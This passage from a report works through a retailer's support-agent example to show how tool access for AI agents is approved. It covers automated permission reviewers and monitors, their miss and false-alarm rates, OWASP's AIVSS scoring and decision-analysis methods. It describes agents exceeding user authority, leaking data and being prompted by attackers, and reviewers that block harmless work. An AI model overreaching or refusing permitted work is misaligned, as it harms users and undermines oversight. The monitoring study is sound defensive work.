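| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removed nearly all the false refusals but also let through more dangerous calls. Anthropic accepted this because people would not put up with a reviewer that blocked one harmless call in twelve.

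The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach and also the least certain. The test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test contains no overreach that everybody missed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it erase the work's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It described the reviewer as an improvement for people who skip permission checks, and as arguably a step backwards for people who consider every action carefully, though the August experiment suggests that there are few such people.

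Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the systems it protects. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% in a test using artificial attacks designed with an outside company, Apollo Research. Yan also cites an independent evaluation in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

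An agent needs a separate reviewer even if the model inside it knows what is dangerous, because the model may not act on that knowledge. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in three ways on 328 simulated tasks in which agents had done something risky. Given a general description of the situation, the models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. Given the full record of the agent's actions, they recognised it 78.2% of the time on average. When the models had to continue the task themselves, they acted safely in fewer than 26% of cases.

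These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The tests also exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers chose tasks in which agents had already failed and every case was risky. A model that called everything dangerous would have scored perfectly on both recognition tests. Adding a second copy of the same model, which only criticised proposed actions, raised the share of safe runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 18.3% to 79.6%. Part of that gain came from reminding the model about safety, since a reminder in the agent's own instructions raised the share to 55.2%.

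Developers should also limit what the separate reviewer reads. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could mislead it. Including the explanations and the results of earlier calls made it worse at spotting overreach. People who approve calls do see the agent's explanations, and the participants who shared unnecessary data had also relied on what the agent told them.

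A reviewer needs clear rules as well. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared models that checked artificial tool calls against 28 rules. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover helped all 23 models that could be compared to catch more violations. One of them, Jev 1.14, caught 98.2% of violations instead of 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions instead of 30.6%. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company with an interest in the subject, and artificial calls may be easier to judge than real ones. But the result supports writing a familiar example beside each grade, which takes the retailer very little effort.

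The rules have to include what the user has allowed. When Hossain and colleagues removed the user's restrictions from their automatic monitor and left only general guidance about sensitive actions, it caught 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. It also raised three times as many false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

When dangerous calls are rare, most of the calls a reviewer blocks can be harmless, even if it judges nearly every call correctly. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, and 10 of them are dangerous. A reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous calls will stop about 9. If it also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, it will wrongly block about 40, so roughly four in five of its blocks will be false alarms.

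The general formula for the share of blocks that are false alarms is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pc*]

where *p* is the share of calls that are dangerous, *c* is the share of dangerous calls that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of harmless calls that it blocks. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*:

| Reviewer | Dangerous calls stopped, of 10 | Harmless calls blocked, of 9,990 | Blocks that are false alarms |
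|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 89%, blocks 0.4% of harmless calls | 8.9 | 40 | 82% |
| Catches 98.2%, blocks 4.8% | 9.8 | 480 | 98% |
| Catches 93.4%, blocks 8.5% | 9.3 | 849 | 99% |

The second row uses the better of the two results for Jev 1.14, and the third uses Anthropic's fast filter alone. Jev catches about one more dangerous call than the reviewer in the first row but causes 440 more interruptions.

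These results are illustrative. The 89% comes from Anthropic's August experiment with clearly dangerous commands, and the 0.4% comes from its March sample of real calls, which used an earlier version of the reviewer. The figure of 10 dangerous calls is invented. False alarms would make up about 31% of the blocks if 100 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, and about 98% if only one were.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked call, and takes this as evidence that its automated reviewer is useful. It may be, but a reviewer with a false refusal rate of 0.4% that checked around 26 calls per session would also block a call in about 10% of sessions, even if nothing dangerous ever happened. Someone has to look at what the reviewer blocked before drawing a conclusion.

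How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a call is blocked. In Claude Code, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as a single retry. If every block goes to a person instead, that person will be right to overrule about four out of five, and will probably come to overrule the rest out of habit. People asked to approve all 10,000 calls would do even worse. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do with their prompts, they would turn down 300 calls, and at the testers' rate they would stop only one or two of the 10 dangerous ones.

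### Who should approve the support agent's calls

For the retailer, the answer depends on the tool. Order lookups should not need individual approval, because there would be hundreds of them, nearly all harmless, and reviewers would pay less attention with each prompt.

Refunds are better suited to a human reviewer, as long as there are only a few dozen a day. The prompt should show the order, the customer's evidence of damage, the exact amount and how much the agent has already refunded that day, because "Refund 85 euros?" alone gives the reviewer almost no basis for a decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that organisations rotate people between tasks to limit fatigue, and that the person who reviews an action should not benefit from its approval. A support manager whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly, for instance, is a poor choice to approve refunds.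 Both proposals are sensible for the retailer, but neither is backed by test results.

If the retailer grants a narrower email tool, the agent may send several hundred replies a day, too many for anyone to read properly. An automated reviewer could check each one against written rules with examples, such as "a reply may mention the customer's own order but nobody else's". It should pass a reply to a person only when it lacks the information to decide. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for their monitor, which can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation".

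The database queries should stay blocked, because a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous calls still misses about one in nine, and a single missed query could expose every customer's data. The retailer could accept that miss rate for refunds of up to 100 euros, where a mistake costs little and staff can usually recover the money.

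## Deciding by weighted scores

When the retailer accepts a few bad refunds because each one costs little, it is informally weighing a risk against a benefit. Weighted scoring does this with arithmetic. Each grade has a number, each criterion has a weight, and a request passes if its weighted total reaches a threshold.

The simplest version is the additive model:

*S* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

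Here *v* is the value a tool's grade earns on a criterion, and *w* is that criterion's weight. In *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, a textbook chapter on scoring methods, Wang and Rangaiah (2025) recommend the model for its transparency, since anyone can redo the sum and see what each criterion contributed.

Suppose the retailer weights its four criteria equally and uses the grades themselves as values. It can then add the grades to get a tool's score. It sets the minimum score at 8, the total for a tool graded 2 on every criterion.

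| Request | Need | Reversibility | Data | Reach | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one order | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 | Pass |
| Read-only queries on the whole database | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Pass |
| Refunds up to 100 euros | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Pass |
| Email to any address | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Fail |

The database queries score one point above the pass mark and higher than refunds, although the fixed rules prohibited them and the careful reviewer refused them. Their scores of 3 for both reversibility and reach offset their score of 1 for data.

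The sum is correct, so the problem must be in its assumptions. Adding grades assumes that the distances between them are meaningful, that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the other grades are, and that a good grade may compensate for a bad one.

### How far apart the grades are

The retailer's grades give only an order, so any three values that rise from grade 1 to grade 3 fit them equally well. The retailer could reasonably choose 0, 3 and 4, since a drop from 2 to 1 is usually more serious than a drop from 3 to 2. With these values, a tool graded 2 on everything scores 12, so 12 becomes the minimum score needed to pass.

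| Request | Values 1, 2, 3 (bar 8) | Values 0, 3, 4 (bar 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one order | 11, pass | 15, pass |
| Refunds up to 100 euros | 8, pass | 12, pass |
| Read-only queries on the whole database | 9, pass | 11, fail |
| Email to any address | 7, fail | 7, fail |

Nobody has changed a grade or a weight, and the bar still stands for the same middling tool. Yet the database queries now fail.

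A little algebra shows when this happens. Call the values of the three grades *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. Refunds score 4*v*₂, and the database queries score *v*₁ + *v*₂ + 2*v*₃. The database queries therefore win only if

2(*v*₃ − *v*₂) > *v*₂ − *v*₁

The database queries win only if twice the step from 2 to 3 exceeds the step from 1 to 2. With the values 1, 2 and 3, twice the upper step is 2 and the lower step is 1, so they win. With the values 0, 3 and 4, twice the upper step is 2 and the lower step is 3, so they lose.

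The retailer can check this condition by asking its managers whether they would let a tool expose every customer's details instead of one customer's, if in return staff could undo its effects in a minute instead of a day and those effects stayed inside the company. Managers who say no should not use equal steps, which commit them to saying yes.

Published scales make similar choices, often without explaining them. Tang and colleagues rated agents' tool calls from 3, for certainly no risk, down to 0, for likely severe harm. A call scores 1 if it would likely do mild harm or possibly do severe harm. That may be a reasonable trade-off between likelihood and severity, but readers who see only an average score can't tell that the scale makes it.

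### When one grade changes the meaning of another

Reach and data show why it can be wrong to value each criterion separately. A tool that posts the shops' opening hours online scores 1 for reach, and raising that to 3 would achieve almost nothing because the hours are public anyway. The same improvement to a tool that exports the customer list could prevent a serious leak, so no single weight for reach suits both tools.

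The same problem arises between tools. The total for email is 7 whether or not the agent can also query the database, even though an attacker could use the two together to steal the customer list. The retailer would have to score sets of tools, or keep its rule about combinations and apply it before scoring.

Wang and Rangaiah list unlimited compensation as a limitation of adding the values. They describe an alternative that raises each value to the power of its criterion's weight and multiplies the results, so one low value pulls the whole score down. With equal weights, the retailer can just multiply the four values. Using 1, 2 and 3, the database queries still score higher, with 2 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 18 against 16 for refunds.

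If the lowest grade were worth 0 instead of 1, the database queries and the email tool would both score 0, whatever their other grades. The lowest grade would then be a veto on every criterion, even need. The weather forecast, for example, would score 0 however harmless it was, because a support agent hardly needs it.

### Choosing the weights

Organisations often set weights by asking managers how important each criterion is. This question is hard to answer sensibly because it leaves out how much the tools differ on that criterion. If every tool on offer handled one customer's details at a time, data protection would give no reason to prefer one over another, even if everyone agreed it was very important.

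Swing weighting asks about a specific improvement instead:

1. The manager imagines a tool with a 1 on every criterion.
2. The manager picks the criterion they would most like to raise to a 3, and gives that change 100 points.
3. The manager gives points to the same change on each other criterion, in proportion.
4. Dividing each number of points by the total gives the weights.

Suppose a manager gives data 100 points, reversibility 60, reach 50 and need 40, which makes the weights 0.40, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the bar is now 2, because the weights add up to 1. The database queries score 2.04 and pass. If the manager had given reach 35 points instead of 50, the queries would have scored 1.98 and failed, and few people could say with confidence which number of points was right.

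Managers who can't agree on points may still agree on an order. Rank-order centroid weights need nothing more. They are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the order, and for *n* criteria the criterion in place *k* gets

*w*ₖ = (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

For four criteria, this gives weights of 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. If the retailer ranks data first, then reversibility, reach and need, the database queries score 1.90 and fail. The method is quick, but it can exaggerate differences, because the top criterion counts more than eight times as much as the bottom one even if the managers thought all four were nearly equal.

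### Comparing criteria in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time. A manager rates how much more important one criterion is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The manager rates every pair, so four criteria need six comparisons.

Wang and Rangaiah work through an example with three unnamed criteria. With the retailer's three risk criteria in their place, the answers look like this:

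| | Data | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Reversibility** | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Reach** | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 |

The top row means that data is three times as important as reversibility and five times as important as reach. The entries below the diagonal are the same comparisons the other way round.

A simple way to get the weights is to divide each entry by the total of its column and then average each row. This gives about 0.62 for data, 0.28 for reversibility and 0.10 for reach. Saaty's own method finds weights whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by the table. It solves *Mw* = *λw*, where *M* is the table, *w* is the list of weights and *λ* is the largest number for which a solution exists. This gives weights of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09, and a *λ* of 3.086.

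The method also checks whether the answers fit together, which these don't quite do. If data is three times as important as reversibility, and reversibility is four times as important as reach, then data should be twelve times as important as reach. The manager said five. (Twelve was not available, since the scale stops at 9.)

With perfectly consistent answers, *λ* would equal the number of criteria, *n*. The consistency index measures the excess:

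(*λ* − *n*) / (*n* − 1) = (3.086 − 3) / 2 = 0.043

Dividing this by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of 0.074. This is below Saaty's limit of 0.1, so the manager's answers pass. If the ratio were above the limit, the manager should revise them. The check detects only contradictions between answers, so a manager who consistently undervalued customers' privacy could still get a perfect result.

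People find it hard to compare criteria consistently. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, asked ten pairs of law students to choose and compare criteria for legal questions. A specialist in such methods trained the students thoroughly, and each pair then worked on two sets of questions. The researchers still discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent, and busy managers would probably do no better.

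Han and colleagues then had language models carry out the whole process, from choosing criteria to picking an answer. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3% of the legal questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, 78.3% when told to follow the process, and 81.7% when a coordinating program created several agents to share the work. Mistral and Llama 3 did noticeably worse when they followed the process in a single prompt or as a single agent, while Qwen2.5 did about the same when it worked in steps.

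These results are modest, since on a set of 60 questions, the size of the final benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's best result would mean five more correct answers. All four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Unlike the legal questions, the retailer's question about how much privacy should count against convenience has no known answer, so a model could draft the comparisons, but the retailer's managers would still have to decide whether they agreed with them.

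### Scores that depend on the other requests

Many scoring methods first rescale the grades so that criteria in different units, such as euros and days, can be compared. On each criterion, min-max scaling gives the worst tool in the batch 0, the best 1, and the others proportionate values in between. If the retailer scales the grades of its four requests this way and adds up each request's values, the highest possible score is 4. The retailer sets the threshold at half of that, 2.0.

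Then someone adds a fifth request, for a tool that reports the weather. The retailer grades it 1 for need and 3 each for reversibility, data and reach.

| Request | Batch of four | Batch with the weather tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one order | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Refunds up to 100 euros | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Email to any address | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Read-only queries on the whole database | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Weather report | – | 3.0 |

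Email to any address passes in the batch of four but fails once the harmless weather tool is added, although nothing about the email tool has changed. No tool in the original batch scored above 2 for data, so email's 2 was the best score and earned a full point. The weather tool scored 3, which reduced email's full point to half a point. The database queries gained half a point because the weather tool is less necessary than they are.

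A support manager who understood this could get email approved by holding back the weather request for a week. The manager could also add a terrible request just to make the others look better.

The extra request also turned a three-way tie into a clear order. Decision analysts use the term rank reversal for cases where adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. They have studied it most closely in TOPSIS, a popular method that ranks options by their distance from two imaginary ones: an ideal option with the batch's best value on every criterion, and a worst option with the batch's worst values. An option's score is its distance from the worst option divided by the sum of its distances from both, so the best possible score is 1.

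In TOPSIS, a new request changes the scaling and can move both imaginary options. With equal weights and the standard scaling, adding the weather tool raises the email tool's score from 0.37 to 0.45 and lowers the database queries' score from 0.63 to 0.53. The original four requests keep their order, but email would now pass a bar set at 0.4. Min-max scaling moved both scores in the opposite direction, so the effect of adding the weather tool depends on the formula as well as the batch.

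The analytic hierarchy process has a related problem when people use it to compare the options as well as the criteria. It divides a fixed total among the options on each criterion, so adding an option reduces the others' shares, and may reduce them more on one criterion than on another. According to *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey found that methods prone to rank reversal are still widely used.

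Costa and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by several researchers, which is to fix the ends of each scale in advance instead of taking them from the batch. They warn that this can be difficult because nobody may know the limits of a scale, and a theoretical limit can be far from any value that occurs, as when marks out of 100 never rise above 40. In their own method, the decision-maker sets two levels on each criterion, one that an option must reach to be considered and one above which further improvement does not raise its score.

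The retailer's task is easier because every scale runs from 1 to 3. If a 1 always earns 0, a 2 earns 0.5 and a 3 earns 1, each tool gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. Those scores happen to match the right-hand column of the table, because the batch with the weather tool includes both a 1 and a 3 on every criterion. With fixed scales, the email tool can't pass just because of the other tools in its batch, but the database queries still pass.

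### Access control by risk score

Computer security researchers were scoring access requests long before AI agents existed. Under the traditional military rule, a person with clearance for secret documents cannot read top-secret ones, however urgent the need. Fuzzy MLS (multi-level security), a 2007 design by researchers at IBM and elsewhere, replaced this rule with an estimate of expected damage, which is the value of the information multiplied by the probability that the reader will leak it. The probability rises with the gap between the document's sensitivity and the reader's clearance. The system allows low-risk requests and refuses those whose risk exceeds an upper limit. For requests in between, it can allow access with precautions, such as closer monitoring.

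Multiplying makes sense in this design because value and probability are quantities, whereas the retailer's grades are labels. Value and probability are hard to estimate, though. An employer has at least some idea how often cleared staff leak documents, but most agent tools have no comparable records.

Agent designs have adopted the idea of a middle band. Surapani and colleagues suggest that a risk score should decide whether an otherwise permitted call needs extra approval or logging, while fixed checks enforce non-negotiable limits.

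*RATION* (2026) combines the two in one system. A language model reads the user's request, identifies the kind of task and extracts any explicit limits, such as the only address the agent may write to. The system adds limits derived from records of earlier tasks, including how many calls the agent may make in total and how many of them may change something or run a program. A monitor that uses no language model then checks each call and keeps a running count. In one example, an attacker prompts the agent to send an email, and the monitor blocks it because the address is wrong. The monitor later intervenes because the agent has made too many changes.

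Counts avoid part of the problem with grades, since ten calls are twice as many as five, even if they are not exactly twice as risky. A running total in euros would suit the retailer's refund tool because the tool's only known limit applies to each call separately.

Other systems use a language model to assign the score directly. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system where a model can rate each tool call from 0 to 1. Scores up to 0.3 count as low risk, up to 0.6 as medium, up to 0.85 as high, and above 0.85 as critical. The instructions describe each band in general terms, such as "moderate risk operations", and nothing defines what a difference of 0.1 means.

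In that system's own test on AgentDojo, it missed 3.93% of the risky cases, fewer than any of the six other methods tested, but it also flagged 36.68% of the harmless ones. If those rates held for 10,000 calls, 10 of them risky, the system would flag about 3,660 harmless calls to catch nine or ten risky ones. A score like this could decide which calls to log in more detail, but it would flag too many for a person to approve each one.

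### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has developed a scoring system specifically for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8, apparently still the latest, to 19 March. It scores vulnerabilities, not requests for tools, so an assessor needs a particular flaw to start from. The assessor takes the flaw's severity from CVSS, the common scoring system for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. The formula then raises this score for the agent's powers and lowers it for any protection in place:

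AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

- *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as the agent's autonomy, its tools, its memory and its ability to modify itself. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1.
- *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical.
- *M* is 1 if mitigation is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong.

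Suppose the retailer's agent has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, its factors add up to 5.0, and someone has published a demonstration of an attack. The result is 6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.94, which OWASP rounds to 7.9 and classes as high. If the retailer then gives the agent much broader tools, the tools factor rises from 0.5 to 1, but the score rises only to 8.1. If somebody now grades the mitigation as partial, the score falls to 6.8, which is medium and lower than the score before the agent got the broader tools.

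OWASP's definition of partial mitigation includes measures that nobody has tested against realistic attacks, so this discount requires little evidence. Partial mitigation also caps the final score at 8.3, so no flaw can be critical. Strong mitigation caps it at 6.7, so even the worst possible flaw, under active attack, counts as medium. OWASP says its designers agreed on 0.67 provisionally and intend to adjust it when organisations report how well mitigation works.

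The tools factor would be hard to score for the database queries. OWASP's guide gives 0 for "read-only tools" and 1 for broad, powerful ones, and its examples of the latter include SQL, the usual language for querying databases. Two careful assessors could therefore score the same request differently, one giving it 0 and the other 1.

OWASP acknowledges that the distances between its scores are not equal. It tells assessors not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. This is good advice, but the formula has already added ten ordinal grades with equal weight and multiplied the result. Scores also don't become more precise near a boundary between categories, yet OWASP treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because it crosses from medium to high. CERT/CC found the same problem in CVSS.

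The scores may also be too high to separate one problem from another. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are rated critical and three high. All ten assume weak or no mitigation, which is the default setting.

An earlier version of the formula, 0.5, ranked flaws differently because it averaged each flaw's severity with the agent's factors. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 could end up at 6.3, whereas in version 0.8 it stays at 8.9 or above unless there is some mitigation. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, applied version 0.5 to Google's protocol for payments by agents and rated 8 of 48 threats as high in at least one arrangement. Some of the other 40 might well have been rated high under version 0.8.

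OWASP recommends that a committee combine the score with qualitative judgement, rather than rely on the score alone, to class each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The class should then determine how thoroughly the organisation reviews the agent before release. OWASP is also working on SSVC-style decision trees to use alongside the scores. AIVSS would still be incomplete for the retailer's requests, because it does not account for how much the agent needs a tool.

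### What a score is still good for

Every method has to weigh need against risk somehow, and a score shows how it was done. A reviewer who only states that the benefits outweigh the risks gives colleagues much less to examine. With a score, two managers who disagree about the database queries can check whether they differ over a grade, the value of a step or a weight. They can run a test if they differ over a grade, but more testing won't help if they differ over a weight, so somebody with the authority to decide should settle it.

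Dawes presented evidence that formulas with equal weights often predict better than experts. This evidence supports scoring less strongly here, because the retailer's total combines a forecast of harm with a choice about how much harm to accept.

The most useful feature of a score may be that the retailer can change the uncertain numbers and see which verdicts survive. Its four criteria have 24 possible orders of importance. For each order, the retailer can calculate rank-order centroid weights and score its requests again, with the bar still at a 2 on everything:

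| Request | Passes with values 1, 2, 3 | Passes with values 0, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one order | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Refunds up to 100 euros | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Read-only queries on the whole database | 16 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Email to any address | 8 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The order lookup is at least as good as the bar on every criterion and better on three, so no choice of weights can make it fail. Refunds also pass every time, but only because they match the bar exactly. They would fail every time if the retailer raised the bar even slightly.

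The verdict on the database queries depends on numbers that the retailer has no good way to choose. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the queries fail whenever data comes first, and also when need comes first and data second. A total of 9 against a bar of 8 does not show this, so the retailer should report the range of results along with the score. It should also settle its values, weights and bar before the next request arrives, because anyone who can adjust them afterwards can choose the verdict on the database queries.

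## Deciding without adding grades together

The retailer's scores became unreliable when it turned grades into numbers and added them up. *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods. Part II* (Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues, 2022) gives summing such ordinal data as an example of what an expert in decision methods should not do.

Other formal methods use only the order of the grades. Some also sort requests instead of ranking them. The top-ranked request can still be dangerous if all the requests are dangerous. Sorting compares each request with a fixed standard, so the result doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. *An overview of multiple criteria sorting methods* (Pirlot, 2020) gives the example of a lender who sorts applicants into "accept", "requires further examination" and "reject". The retailer's equivalent categories are "approve", "refer to a person" and "refuse".

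### What dominance settles

One request dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The retailer should approve any request that dominates one it has already approved, and refuse any request dominated by one it has already refused. Applying this rule doesn't require weights, values or a pass mark.

The retailer's four requests make six pairs. The order lookup dominates the other three requests, which settles three pairs. Dominance settles nothing in the remaining three:

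| Pair | First is better on | First is worse on |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and database queries | Data | Reversibility, reach |
| Refunds and email | Reversibility, reach | Need |
| Email and database queries | Need, data | Reversibility, reach |

Even the settled pairs don't help much. Approving the lookup says nothing about the other three tools, because they are all worse.

Past decisions settle more cases as they accumulate. Suppose the retailer has approved the lookup and refunds and refused the database queries. Of the 81 possible combinations of grades, 16 are at least as good as refunds, so the retailer should approve them. Another 18 are no better than the database queries, so it should refuse them. That leaves 47 combinations undecided, including the one for email.

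Dominance is also an easy way to check decisions made by other methods. If someone fills in an 81-row decision table by hand and refuses a row that is better on every criterion than a row they approved, the table contains a mistake. The retailer's three rules pass this check. But an approval by dominance must still satisfy the rule about combinations of tools.

### Rules from past decisions

A retailer that has made many decisions can use the dominance-based rough set approach to infer the rules it seems to follow. People provide examples of decisions, which Słowiński, Greco and Matarazzo say in *Dominance-based Rough Set Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Support* is easier than providing weights and thresholds.

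The approach grew out of an older theory of rough sets that ignored the order of grades. Błaszczyński, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Dominance-based Rough Set Approach, basic ideas and main trends*, explain the difference with two cars. The older theory treats top speeds of 180 and 200 km/h only as different values, but a buyer may prefer the faster car.

Suppose the retailer's records also contain a fifth request, for a tool that gives customers store credit. Its grades were 2 for need, 3 for reversibility, 2 for data and 2 for reach, and a reviewer refused it. But the retailer approved the refund tool, whose grades were no better on any criterion.

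The approach separates certain decisions from doubtful ones with two tests. A request is certainly approvable if the retailer approved every recorded request that is at least as good as it, including the request itself. It is possibly approvable if the retailer approved at least one recorded request that is no better than it. In symbols, where *A* is the set of approved requests, *D*⁺(*x*) contains the requests at least as good as *x*, and *D*⁻(*x*) contains those no better than *x*:

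- *x* is certainly approvable if *D*⁺(*x*) ⊆ *A*
- *x* is possibly approvable if *D*⁻(*x*) ∩ *A* is not empty

The lookup is certainly approvable. Refunds and the store credit are only possibly approvable, because the retailer approved refunds but refused the store credit, which is at least as good. Both decisions are therefore in doubt, and the tests can't show which is wrong.

Someone has to find out why the two decisions conflict. The second reviewer may just have been stricter. Or customers may be able to resell the credit to strangers, in which case its grade for reach should be 1 and the decisions no longer conflict. An inconsistency may therefore be due to a wrong grade or a missing criterion, as well as a careless reviewer.

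Once the records are consistent, the approach extracts "if, then" rules from them. Belahcène and colleagues explain that it gives priority to rules with as few conditions as possible, because these cover more new cases. This is risky when there are few records. Suppose the retailer decides to approve the store credit after all, so that it has approved three requests and refused only the database queries. The single rule "if the data grade is at least 2, then approve" would fit every decision, but it would approve email to any address.

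If the retailer adds a refusal of the email tool to its records, the rule has to change. It could require at least a 2 for both data and reversibility. It would still leave out need, because the retailer has never refused a tool for being useless. The rules can only reflect the kinds of request that reviewers have already seen, and they repeat any mistake that reviewers make consistently.

### ELECTRE TRI, step by step

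A retailer without enough past decisions can write down its standard instead, as some schools do with exam marks. In *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods. Part I*, Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues (2022) describe a rule under which students pass the year if they score at least 8 out of 20 in every subject and below 10 in no more than two.

The same ideas underlie ELECTRE TRI, a sorting method from 1992 that belongs to the outranking family. In its simpler form it works like this:

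1. The retailer chooses a profile, which is the grade it normally expects on each criterion before it approves a tool. Here the profile is 2, 2, 2, 2.
2. It gives each criterion a weight, here 0.25, and adds up the weights of the criteria on which the request is at least as good as the profile. The total is the request's concordance.
3. It compares the concordance with a cut-off, here 0.7. A request below the cut-off fails.
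4. It checks for a veto, which is a grade so far below the profile that the request fails whatever its concordance. Here a data grade of 1 is a veto.

In symbols, if *x*ᵢ is the request's grade on criterion *i*, *b*ᵢ is the profile's grade and *w*ᵢ is the weight, the request passes if

Σ *w*ᵢ (over the criteria where *x*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ) ≥ 0.7

and no grade triggers a veto.

| Request | Criteria that reach the profile | Concordance | Without the veto | With the veto |
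|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one order | All four | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds up to 100 euros | All four | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| Read-only queries on the whole database | Need, reversibility, reach | 0.75 | Pass | Fail |
| Email to any address | Need, data | 0.50 | Fail | Fail |

The method adds weights but never adds grades. A 3 counts as much as a 2 because both reach the profile, so changing the grades' values from 1, 2, 3 to 0, 3, 4 has no effect. The database queries' 3s for reversibility and reach help them no more than 2s would.

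*Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) describes such methods as non-compensatory, but that is not entirely true without the veto. In the case of the database queries, three acceptable grades would then outweigh the bad one.

To refer some requests to a person, the retailer needs a second, lower profile. It could use 1, 1, 2, 1, whose only requirement is a data grade of at least 2. A request goes into the best category whose profile it passes. The email tool fails the profile for approval but passes the lower one, so it goes to a person. The database queries fail both because of the veto, so the retailer refuses them. All four verdicts match those the decision table gave before the retailer added its rule about combinations.

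The original version of ELECTRE TRI is more complicated because a grade just below the profile can count in part and a veto can build up gradually. Each bad grade gets a discordance *d* between 0 and 1. If *d* is greater than the concordance *c*, the method multiplies *c* by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*). With a discordance of 0.8 for data, the result for database queries would fall from 0.75 to 0.75 × 0.2/0.25 = 0.6, which is below the cut-off. These refinements suit measurements such as prices better than they suit three coarse grades. They also require extra thresholds, and Belahcène and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest model that might work.

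### Choosing the cut-off and the veto

With four equally weighted criteria, the concordance can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore requires a tool to reach the profile on at least three criteria, and a cut-off of 0.8 requires all four. "Three out of four" is easier to discuss than 0.7.

| Cut-off | Criteria needed for approval | Database queries, no veto | Database queries, veto | Email |
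|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Approved | Not approved | Approved |
| 0.7 | 3 | Approved | Not approved | Not approved |
| 0.8 | 4 | Not approved | Not approved | Not approved |

All three cut-offs are within the usual range of 0.5 to 1. Prombo's *Electre_tri*, the documentation for a program that runs the method, gives a default of 0.75. A retailer that used this default would again need only three of the four criteria, and without a veto it would approve the database queries.

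The choice matters even though ELECTRE TRI and the decision table agree on the four requests. Across all 81 combinations, they disagree on 24:

| Method | Approve | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision table | 16 | 38 | 27 |
| ELECTRE TRI, cut-off 0.7, data veto | 40 | 14 | 27 |
| ELECTRE TRI, cut-off 0.8, data veto | 16 | 38 | 27 |

Each of the 24 combinations has a single 1, for need, reversibility or reach. For example, a tool that permanently deletes one customer's account might have a 1 for reversibility and 2s for everything else. The decision table sends it to a person, but with a cut-off of 0.7, ELECTRE TRI approves it. With a cut-off of 0.8, the two methods agree on every combination.

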